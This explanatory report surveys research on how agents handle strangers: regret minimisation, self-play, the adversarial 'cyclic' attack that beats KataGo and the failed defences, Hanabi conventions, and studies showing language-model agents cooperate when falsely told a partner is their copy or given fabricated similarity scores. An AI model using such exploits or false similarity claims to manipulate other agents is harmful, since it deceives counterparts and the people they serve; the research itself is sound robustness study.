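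Reciprocity limits losses in a similar way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a tit-for-tat player's total score can fall at most 1 below its security value, however long the game lasts. It loses 1 when the other player first defects, then defects until the other player cooperates again. It scores 5 in that round, which more than makes up for the next betrayal. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the pattern. Reciprocity also requires the two players to meet again and recognise each other.

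### Minimising the largest regret

Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, the difference between what the agent earns and the most it could have earned against the same counterpart. Recall the 100-round prisoner's dilemma against a counterpart that either always defects or is a trigger type, which never forgives a defection. The agent chooses an opening move, then continues to cooperate if both players cooperated and defects otherwise. Comparing only these two plans gives:

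| Opening move | Payoff against constant defector | Payoff against trigger type | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 99 | 300 | 99 | 1 |
| Defect | 100 | 104 | 100 | 196 |

An agent following maximin defects, which protects it from losing 1 but could leave it 196 worse off than cooperating would. An agent minimising its largest regret cooperates. Maximin gives most weight to the counterparts against whom the agent does worst, even if its choice barely changes the result, whereas minimising regret gives most weight to those against whom its choice matters most.

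Researchers use this idea to train agents for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent works with partners it hasn't met. *ROTATE* (2025) argues that an agent will cooperate well with unknown, competent partners if its training minimises the largest regret that any competent partner could cause. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) analyses both worst-case payoff and worst-case regret. It proves that if an agent is trained to maximise its worst-case payoff over one set of scenarios, its worst-case payoff over a new set will be nearly as high, as long as each new scenario is close enough to one from training. Neither result guarantees much against an exploiter whose methods are unlike anything in training.

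Minimising regret can still be too cautious, because it ignores how likely each counterpart is. Suppose a buyer can get a lens for 80. Their regret would be 80 if they bought from a fraud and 20 if they turned down an honest seller. If they can only accept or decline, minimising regret means declining, even if 95% of sellers are honest and buying would gain 15 on average.

### Does resisting exploitation make a model punitive?

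Training an agent to resist exploitation may also make it punitive. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group particularly concerned about conflicts between AI systems, asks under what conditions this happens. Taylor defines punitiveness as a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers, and distinguishes it from desirable behaviour such as enforcing norms and deterring harm.

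In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and the trigger strategy are equally hard to exploit, since neither can end up more than 1 point below its security value. But if the other player defects by accident in round 10 of 100 and then returns to cooperating, tit-for-tat retaliates once, while the trigger strategy defects for the remaining 90 rounds. One round of retaliation is enough to make a single defection unprofitable, because the defector gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. A training reward that counted only losses to exploiters would score the two strategies the same, so it might produce either.

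An agent can resist exploitation without punishing anyone, by checking claims, limiting its stakes or declining to deal. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment retaliated against defectors but cooperated with cooperators, so learning to resist exploitation didn't make them hostile to everyone. To find out whether such agents are punitive, researchers would also need to measure how long they retaliate and whether they stop when the other side cooperates again.

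Punitiveness could also come from training that wasn't meant to teach it. Taylor describes experiments in which Maxime Riché fine-tunes models to act selfishly in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then tests them in settings where self-interest may favour cooperation. Other experiments train models to be spiteful in simple games and test whether the spite carries over to different situations. Similar experiments could train a model only to refuse bad deals, then test whether it punishes a counterpart when doing so lowers its own payoff.

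## What happens when an agent assumes that others are like itself?

An agent can also assume that its counterpart thinks and acts as it does. Developers rarely state this assumption, but some common training methods build it in. It can let a weak opponent exploit a very strong player, and it can stop two willing partners from working together. But copies of the same AI model do meet, and the assumption may then give them a reason to cooperate.

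### How self-play builds in the assumption

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. The copies share its habits, so it learns what works against those habits, even though nobody has told it what to expect from others.

Programs that search ahead can make the same assumption again when they search. KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, has a neural network that suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo chooses its moves by using this network to explore possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that such a program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. That makes sense in self-play, where the opponent has the same network, but the program searches the same way against an unknown opponent.

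In theory, an agent that assumes its opponent is like itself needn't be exploitable in a two-player zero-sum game, because idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for any program to play optimally, so every program must have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether an opponent could find them with little compute.

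### The attack on KataGo

The researchers trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat one frozen version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its internal weights. The training had three main features:

- The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
- It played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead.
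- In its own search, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's moves.

The adversary therefore didn't assume that its opponent was like itself, but its model of KataGo left out KataGo's search. Simulating the search as well raised an early adversary's win rate from 15% to 88% against a KataGo limited to 8 "visits" a move (a measure of how much it searches).

That early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, they trained another adversary, which found the "cyclic" attack. It gets KataGo to surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring in turn and captures it. Using 600 visits a move, it had these results against the original KataGo:

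| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary was trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

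In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. Self-play probably failed to correct this error because a copy of KataGo would misjudge the same positions in the same way. Its evaluations would not lead it toward those positions, so KataGo would rarely lose because of them.

KataGo's immediate mistake was therefore to misjudge the board, not its opponent. The assumption of similarity had caused this weakness earlier, by limiting the positions KataGo learned from. A test that only measured what an agent expects of strangers could miss such a weakness.

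Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it modelled both as KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

### Attempts to harden Go programs

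In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was in progress. By May 2023, a version using only 32 visits won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

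- **More training on attack positions.** The KataGo of May 2024 lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender lost 42% of games to the final adversary at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** A program built on a vision transformer, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

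Defending against an attack that never changes was easy, but the programs failed against variations that a human would find no harder to handle. The transformer was vulnerable too, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They didn't test a strong program trained without self-play, so this is still a conjecture. They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents.

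The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the hardened programs as still exploitable by new adversaries. KataGo also lost a match 2–1 to the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, in July 2026. Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move in the deciding game, which was mainly a contest for territory. The match is therefore weak evidence about whether cyclic attacks still work.

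### Private conventions in Hanabi

In a cooperative game, an agent that assumes its partners are like itself can hurt both itself and them. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on their partners for hints about colours and numbers.

Agents trained by self-play learn to give hints private meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a player hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left. A copy of the player will understand this, but an unfamiliar partner will think the hint identifies its blue cards.

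Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much worse agents do when they wrongly assume that their partners are like themselves. They trained 12 agents to play a cooperative card game by the same self-play method, varying only the random starting point and some details of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points when each played with itself, but only 2.52 when they played with one another. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

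The partners here share a score and are both trying to raise it, so neither is exploiting the other. The loss comes only from mistaken expectations, as in the stag hunt between two cautious players.

### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues illustrate their solution with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, because that scores 1 when it plays with a copy of itself. Two agents trained separately will agree only about one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. If both choose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out, they get 0.9.

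Other-play trains an agent to make choices like this by pairing it with a scrambled version of itself. If *J* is the average score of two players' strategies, the method looks for the strategy that maximises:

average over all relabellings *φ* of *J*(player 1's strategy, *φ*(player 2's strategy))

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player during training, so one player's blue might be the other's green. This relabelling doesn't change the game, but a rule that gives blue a special meaning fails, so the agents have to find rules that work whatever the colours are called.

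The researchers also tested an extra training task, in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. The average scores were:

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely worsened the agents' results with their own copies and greatly improved their results with strangers. Some private conventions remained. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled.

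Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The two agents' training also differed in other ways, so other-play may not explain the whole gap.

Other-play still assumes some similarity between partners. Hu and colleagues prove that it is the best method for an agent whose partner also uses it, and they assume that partners' designers have prepared them to play with strangers. Designers also have to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding these relabellings is computationally hard in general. They got competitive results without them by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with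 the one before it.

### Conventions that seem natural to language models

Language models can make a similar mistake without being trained on the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If Bob is a stranger, the two haven't agreed what the light means, so Alice's best choice is to let him see the animal, which guarantees the pair 5 points.

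In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted that any meaning for the light was arbitrary, but decided that "on" usually meant cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it naturally meant dog. Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently enough to succeed with a copy of itself.

Hayler and colleagues then told models that their partner was an identical copy. This could have helped, since two copies with the same stable convention would score 10. But GPT-5.2 went from paying to show the animal about 75% of the time to doing so only about 5% of the time. It turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so a copy could learn nothing from the signal. An agent that can't predict its own behaviour therefore gains little from correctly believing that its counterpart is a copy.

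A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe 5 points consistently, but in other games it stopped them from forming a useful convention as they played. More capable models weren't reliably better. For example, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

### When similarity is a reason to cooperate

Two agents that think alike may have a reason to cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If they will almost certainly make the same choice, the only likely outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each agent, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each.

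This argument is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should defect.

For an agent that accepts the argument, the similarity needn't be perfect. Suppose the counterpart mirrors the agent's choice with probability *b*. The level of *b* at which cooperation pays depends on what the counterpart does the rest of the time:

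| When it isn't mirroring the agent, the counterpart | Cooperation pays if *b* is above |
|---|---|
| always defects | 1/3 |
| always cooperates | 1/2 |
| does the opposite of the agent | 5/7 |

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. Before a one-round prisoner's dilemma, they gave each of nine models a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and never at higher scores. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

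The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs and seldom about the good of both players. They seem to have cooperated more because they expected the counterpart to do the same than out of generosity.

### False claims of similarity

A counterpart that wants cooperation can claim to be a copy of the agent. Cooperating gains the agent 2 if the claim is true and loses it 1 if the counterpart is lying and defects, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. But the claim is easy to make, and if agents act on it, every defector has a reason to make it.

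Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the similarity score even when Kundu and colleagues described it as based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised it as noise, but they still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate agents in real use by fabricating scores.

Models can also overestimate similarity when nobody is deceiving them. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models' answers seldom agreed, so similarity scores based on those answers were low, and almost all the models defected. When the models instead read one another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and cooperated far more.

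In an earlier experiment, Long and Teplica (2025, *The AI in the Mirror*) had pairs of different models play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points and could contribute some to a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point contributed therefore left the contributor 0.2 points worse off and gave the other player 0.8. Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

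The lie changed average contributions by up to about 4 points a round, but the direction depended on the models' instructions. When both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 more. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 0.4 less. For most of the models, a gap of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, before they had seen any moves, so it must have come from what they assumed about the other player.

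The effects were much smaller with reworded instructions, no reminders of who the opponent was and no request for reasoning, shrinking to 0.1 and 0.5 points in the selfish pairing. In a third experiment, with four real copies playing together, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it had collective instructions and knew that the others were copies. These models are now old, and the mixed results suggest that a liar couldn't count on the claim to work. When it does work, the liar can profit. If a believer contributes 3 extra points, the believer loses 0.6 and the liar gains 2.4.

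Agents that can read each other's code don't need to take such claims on trust. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a program, known since the 1980s, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Lying to it is useless, but even a trivial difference in the code makes it defect.

Language model agents would rarely pass such a test. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same model, instructions and surrounding software. In the lens market, the buyer's and seller's agents might run on the same model, but the buyer's agent has instructions to pay as little as possible and the seller's to charge as much as it can.

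## Do people trust strangers too much or too little?

Researchers can test people's baseline assumption about strangers directly, by asking participants how many strangers will behave honestly and then counting how many do. People usually guess too low. But they often trust strangers anyway, and they tend to believe what strangers tell them, so their pessimism doesn't reliably protect them.

### The trust game

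The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known version of the trust game in 1995. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 32 pairs of students played once, anonymously. Each player had $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, and the researchers tripled the amount sent. The second player then decided how much to return. A second player who cares only about money will return nothing, so a first player who expects this should send nothing.

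Of the 32 first players, 30 sent something, and five sent the full $10. The first players sent an average of $5.16 and got back about 50 cents less. The six who sent $5 got back an average of $7.17, and the five who sent $10 roughly broke even. The overall loss came from the other 19 senders, who together sent $85 and got back about $55.

Berg and colleagues showed a summary of these results to a new group of players. The first players sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46, so they now made a profit. With about 30 pairs in each group, the difference in returns was only weakly significant. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) reports that first players have lost money on average in many later experiments too.

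We can't tell from these amounts what the first players believed. Someone might send $5 because they expect $7 back, or because they are happy to give a stranger $15.

### Expecting too little and trusting anyway

*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies that Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning published in 2009, which looked separately at what people believed and what they did. The studies used a simpler game, in which a participant could keep $5 or give it to a partner, who would receive $20. The partner could then return $10 or keep everything. A participant who trusted the partner would therefore end up either $5 better off or $5 worse off, so the trust threshold was 50%.

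Participants estimated the chance that their partner would return the money. They also gave the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet $5 to end up with $10. This measures the risk they would accept when no other person is involved.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of a return | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance required for the bet | 62% | 75% |
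| Partners who actually returned money | 79% | 90% |
| Participants who should have trusted, given their own two answers | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who did trust | 64% | 56% |

Participants therefore trusted more than their own beliefs justified, but less than the facts did. In the first study, giving the money away was worth $7.90 on average, compared with $5 for keeping it. If only the 30% whose answers justified trusting had trusted, average earnings would have fallen from about $6.86 to $5.87. The two errors partly cancelled out, so participants would have earned less if they had acted on their beliefs without correcting them. Dunning and colleagues similarly report that people who discuss the decision in a group trust less, which looks more rational but makes them forgo profits.

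Dunning and colleagues think people trust because they feel they ought to. Refusing would imply that the partner is dishonest, and most people are reluctant to insult a stranger. Wanting to look good doesn't seem to be the reason, since people trusted just as often when their decision was completely private.

In a later pair of studies, the same students played a trust game and a game with the same payoffs in which both players moved at once, presented as a choice between "up" and "down". In the trust game, 63% of students in one study and 56% in the other trusted their partner, but only 31% and 36% made the equivalent choice in the simultaneous game. They expected somewhat less of their partner in the simultaneous game, but not by enough to explain the difference. Other people said the trust game reminded them of doing someone a favour, while the simultaneous game reminded them of gambling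 or chess.

A counterpart could exploit this sense of obligation without changing anyone's beliefs. Dunning and colleagues mention research on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure should make clients warier, but it can make the advice harder to refuse, because refusing would suggest the adviser is insincere.

### Why the pessimism persists

People commonly underestimate how many others are trustworthy. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that about 75% of people prove trustworthy in games of this kind, and that participants guess 20 to 30% too low. Senior managers at an international bank played the game in 51 seminars, and every group underestimated the true share by at least 15%.

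One likely reason is that people who refuse to trust a stranger never find out whether they were wrong, which is also why self-confirming beliefs persist. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched 56 short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one with money. Some learned after every decision whether the person was trustworthy, some learned this only about the people they had trusted, and some got no feedback.

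Participants became less cynical only when they got feedback on everyone. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, they initially guessed that 52% of the people were trustworthy, when the true figure was 80%. Full feedback raised their estimate to 71%. Feedback on only the people they trusted didn't help, even though most of those people must have turned out to be honest. Perhaps participants concluded that they were good at picking honest people and went on thinking badly of the rest.

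People also overestimate how many others will lie for money. *Beliefs versus Reality*, by Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, combined 31 comparisons from 11 experiments, with 8,126 responses. On average, participants overestimated the share of people who lied by 13.6 percentage points. In most of the experiments, people guessed a die roll in their heads and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but the researchers could estimate how many had. If 60 people guess, about 10 should be right by luck, so if 25 say they were right, about 15 are lying.

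About 30% of participants cheated, while a sample of managers expected 55% (Dolan, 2026, *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*). Telling managers the true rate reduced their stated support for workplace surveillance. All these participants were in the United States, but Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues found a similar overestimate in Turkey, Canada and South Africa (*Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*).

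In all these experiments, the strangers were a more or less ordinary sample of people, and none of them had sought out the participant. An estimate of trustworthiness that is too low for people in general may be about right for strangers who cold-call with an investment offer.

### Believing what strangers say

Research on lie detection seems to contradict all this. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe one another by default and that this serves them well. His main evidence is truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. In Levine's experiments, people have always judged more than half of the messages honest. In the first, published in 1990, he and a colleague made some participants suspicious, and even they tended to believe the messages.

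Truth bias makes people better at recognising honest messages than at recognising lies, so their overall accuracy depends on the mix:

accuracy = (share of honest messages × accuracy on honest messages) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Most experiments use half of each, as *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) points out, and people then do only slightly better than chance. Everyday conversation probably contains far fewer lies. Suppose a listener correctly accepts 70% of honest messages and correctly rejects 40% of lies:

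| Share of messages that are honest | Listener's accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% | 10% |

A listener this bad at spotting lies would do better to believe everything when nearly everyone is honest, but doing so among liars fails almost every time. Levine adds in *When to believe lies* that assessing every incoming message would be an unthinkable burden.

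Accuracy also counts a missed lie and a doubted truth as equal errors, but they aren't equally bad for a buyer who could lose 80 on a broken lens. The listener in the example accepts 60% of lies whatever the mix of lies and truths, so a liar who can choose whom to approach succeeds just as often in an honest population as in a dishonest one.

People can be pessimistic about strangers and still believe what they say, because the two involve different judgments. In the trust game, people estimate how others will act when money tempts them. In a lie-detection experiment, they judge whether a particular statement is true. The experiments by Martuza and colleagues suggest that the level of generality matters as well, since their participants were too pessimistic about lying itself. They were estimating how many people would lie when the temptation was obvious, and had no particular message to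 judge. A lens buyer might likewise think a third of sellers are dishonest and still believe this seller's description. A cheat can then deceive the buyer with a plausible story, despite the buyer's low opinion of strangers.

Whether people trust too much or too little may also depend on the situation. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* found that people often decided whether to trust without looking up how much the other player stood to gain by betraying them. When they did know, they underestimated how much this temptation mattered. The paper concludes that people trust too much when the other player is unlikely to reciprocate and too little when reciprocation is likely. An exploiter profits from the misplaced trust, even if people are too suspicious on average.

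### Do cynics earn less?

If people are generally too pessimistic, the most cynical should lose the most by it. In *Cynical beliefs about human nature and income* (2016), Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht found that Americans who held cynical beliefs had lower incomes than others two and nine years later. In German data, according to Dawn (2015), the least cynical people's monthly income rose by about 240 euros over nine years, while the most cynical people's income didn't rise significantly. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that cynics miss opportunities to cooperate and spend too much on protecting themselves.

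Their comparison of 41 countries supports this explanation, though they call it tentative. The income gap was smaller where homicide was common and helpful behaviour was rare. Pacific Standard's *The High Cost of Cynicism* reports that cynics in the harshest countries earned about as much as other people.

It is hard to tell whether cynicism causes the lower income. Measuring beliefs before income rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but people whose careers are already going badly may become cynical before their income falls behind. Brandt, Wetherell and Henry (2015), in *Changes in income predict change in social trust*, found that a model in which rising income leads to more trust fitted data from the United States and Britain better than one in which rising trust leads to more income.

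Cognitive ability could also affect both cynicism and income. Stavrova and Ehlebracht found in *The cynical genius illusion* that cynics generally do worse on tests of cognitive ability, although most people expect the opposite. Their income studies found that differences in health, education and personality didn't fully explain the income gap between cynics and others, but controlling for those differences may miss part of the effect of ability.

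Too much trust also seems to cost people money. *The Right Amount of Trust* finds that income is highest among people with intermediate beliefs about how trustworthy others are. It estimates that a large error in either direction lowers income by about as much as not going to college. Very trusting people are cheated more often, while very suspicious people miss profitable opportunities. The study attributes part of the error to the habit, described in the previous section, of expecting others to be as trustworthy or untrustworthy as oneself. These are survey correlations too, so it is again hard to infer cause.

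### Treating a single meeting as the first of many

People may cooperate with strangers they will never meet again because, for most of human history, they could seldom be sure that they wouldn't meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) simulated this idea with populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The agents met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring. Some games lasted one round and others continued. An agent couldn't tell which kind it was in, but it saw a cue that tended to be higher in repeated games. It then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout.

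In the first set of simulations, agents used Bayes' rule to judge whether a game was more likely to be one-off or repeated. At first, they almost never cooperated in games they judged to be one-offs, but natural selection could change that rate. In one example, half of all games were one-offs, and agents were wrong 16% of the time when they judged a game to be one. They evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they judged to be one-offs if repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and in 96% if repeated games averaged 10. With clearer cues, only 7% of these judgments were wrong, but agents still cooperated 47% of the time when repeated games averaged 10 rounds.

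The trust threshold explains why. Against a tit-for-tat partner, defecting earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterward, while mutual cooperation earns 2 a round. Cooperating therefore earns 1 less than defecting in a one-off game, but 7 more over five rounds. Cooperating earns more on average if the chance of a five-round game, rather than a one-off, is above 12.5%. With ten rounds, the threshold is about 5.6%.

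In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection could change how much evidence they needed to believe a game would be repeated. They ended up cooperating in about 60% of one-off games and defecting in only 1% of repeated ones. Someone who saw only the agents' choices could easily have confused the two sets, even though agents in the first had accurate beliefs and acted generously despite them, while agents in the second had biased beliefs.

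Cooperation in one-off games still evolved when Delton and colleagues added accidental defections and replaced tit-for-tat with a strategy that never forgives. But the simulations don't explain why Dunning's students, who knew that both of their games were one-offs, were much more generous in the trust game than in the other. Perhaps a situation that resembles doing a favour is itself a cue that the relationship will continue.

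The simulated agents also couldn't choose their partners, so defectors couldn't seek out the generous ones, and an agent that trusted the wrong partner lost only 1. If it had lost 7, the threshold in the five-round example would have been 50%. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes the opposite evolutionary argument, that people underestimate strangers' honesty because misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust. Either argument can be right, depending on how the loss from one betrayal compares with the gain from a lasting relationship.

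## How rational do language models assume others to be?

Language models usually expect other AI models to reason further than people do. Against people, they also play as if they had thought further ahead than most people would. Winning against people requires thinking slightly further than they do, so this alone doesn't show that the models overestimate people. A fair test compares a model's choice with the best reply to what people actually do.

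### The guessing game

Most of the evidence comes from a game in which each player secretly picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Researchers describe players by their level of reasoning:

- A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. If such players pick at random, they average 50.
- A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and guesses 33, which is two-thirds of 50.
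- A level-2 player expects level 1 and guesses 22.
- A level-3 player expects level 2 and guesses 15.

Each further level multiplies the guess by two-thirds, so the guesses approach 0. If all players are fully rational and know this about one another, they all guess 0.

Against real people, 0 is usually a bad guess. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses in the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment clustered near 37. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who overestimates the others' reasoning and guesses 0 can miss by about as much as one who underestimates it and guesses 50.

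In a large group where everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a player's best guess is two-thirds of the average it expects. A guess of 20 therefore suggests that the player expects an average of 30. This inference fails if the player reasons badly or is repeating an answer it has read somewhere.

The two-player version is a useful check on reasoning because beliefs about the opponent don't matter there. Two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, so 0 can never lose and a high guess is a failure of skill. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategizing with AI* that only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of people at conferences on decision-making chose 0 in an earlier experiment. The five language models they tested also failed to identify this strategy.

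### Guesses against people and against AI

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play the guessing game. The instructions described the opponents as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you", and each model answered 50 times under each description, for a total of 4,200 trials. Kim classed 21 of the models as telling the opponents apart. Their typical (median) guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Some individual medians were:

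| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim calls the ability to tell opponents apart "self-awareness", but says this doesn't mean consciousness. The label is still misleading. A model could guess 20 against humans and 0 against AI simply because it has learned that computers are logical, without representing anything about itself. The difference between guesses against "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is better evidence for a self-model, but it was small. It averaged 1.15 points across the models' medians, and 13 of the 21 models had the same median under both descriptions. Kim also warns that the results may depend on the wording of the instructions. Whether or not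 the models are self-aware, most of them acted as if AI opponents would reason much further than people.

The models may have overestimated how rational other AI models are. If all 28 had played in one group, each making its average guess against "other AI models", the average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's guess of 9 would have beaten GPT-5's guess of 0. Without the seven models that Kim classed as not telling opponents apart, the winning number would have been about 3.3, and 0 would have beaten 9. The better guess depends on which models are playing, so an agent that knows only that its opponents are AI models still has to guess which ones.

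### Comparing the guesses with real people

Kim collected no guesses from people, but Alekseenko and colleagues compared models' guesses with those of participants in earlier experiments. They gave 16 versions of the game, with different rules and descriptions of the opponents, to five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They collected 50 responses at a time. The models' guesses generally moved in the direction that theory predicts, and were systematically closer to the equilibrium than people's guesses. Teo summarises the guesses as about 18 for the models and 37 for people.

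Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. But human players may themselves be wrong about their competitors, so this doesn't show whether the models overestimated people. To check, the table compares a guess of 20, the typical guess against humans in Kim's study, with the number that would have won. The winning number leaves out the model's own small effect on the average.

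| Group of people | Their average guess | Winning number | Error of a guess of 20 | Error of a guess of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's participants | 37 | 25 | 5 too low | 25 too low |
| Students in groups of 18 | 29 | 19 | 1 too high | 19 too low |
| Professionals in groups of 18 | 19 | 13 | 7 too high | 13 too low |

A model that guesses 20 somewhat overestimates how rational Nagel's participants were, is almost exactly right about the students, and underestimates the professionals. If people averaged 37, the average guess of 18 that Teo reports would be about 7 too low, while a guess of 37 would be 12 too high. This comparison is rough because the rules differed between the 16 versions. Overall, the models' guesses would often beat the average person's, and they don't show that models greatly overestimate people.

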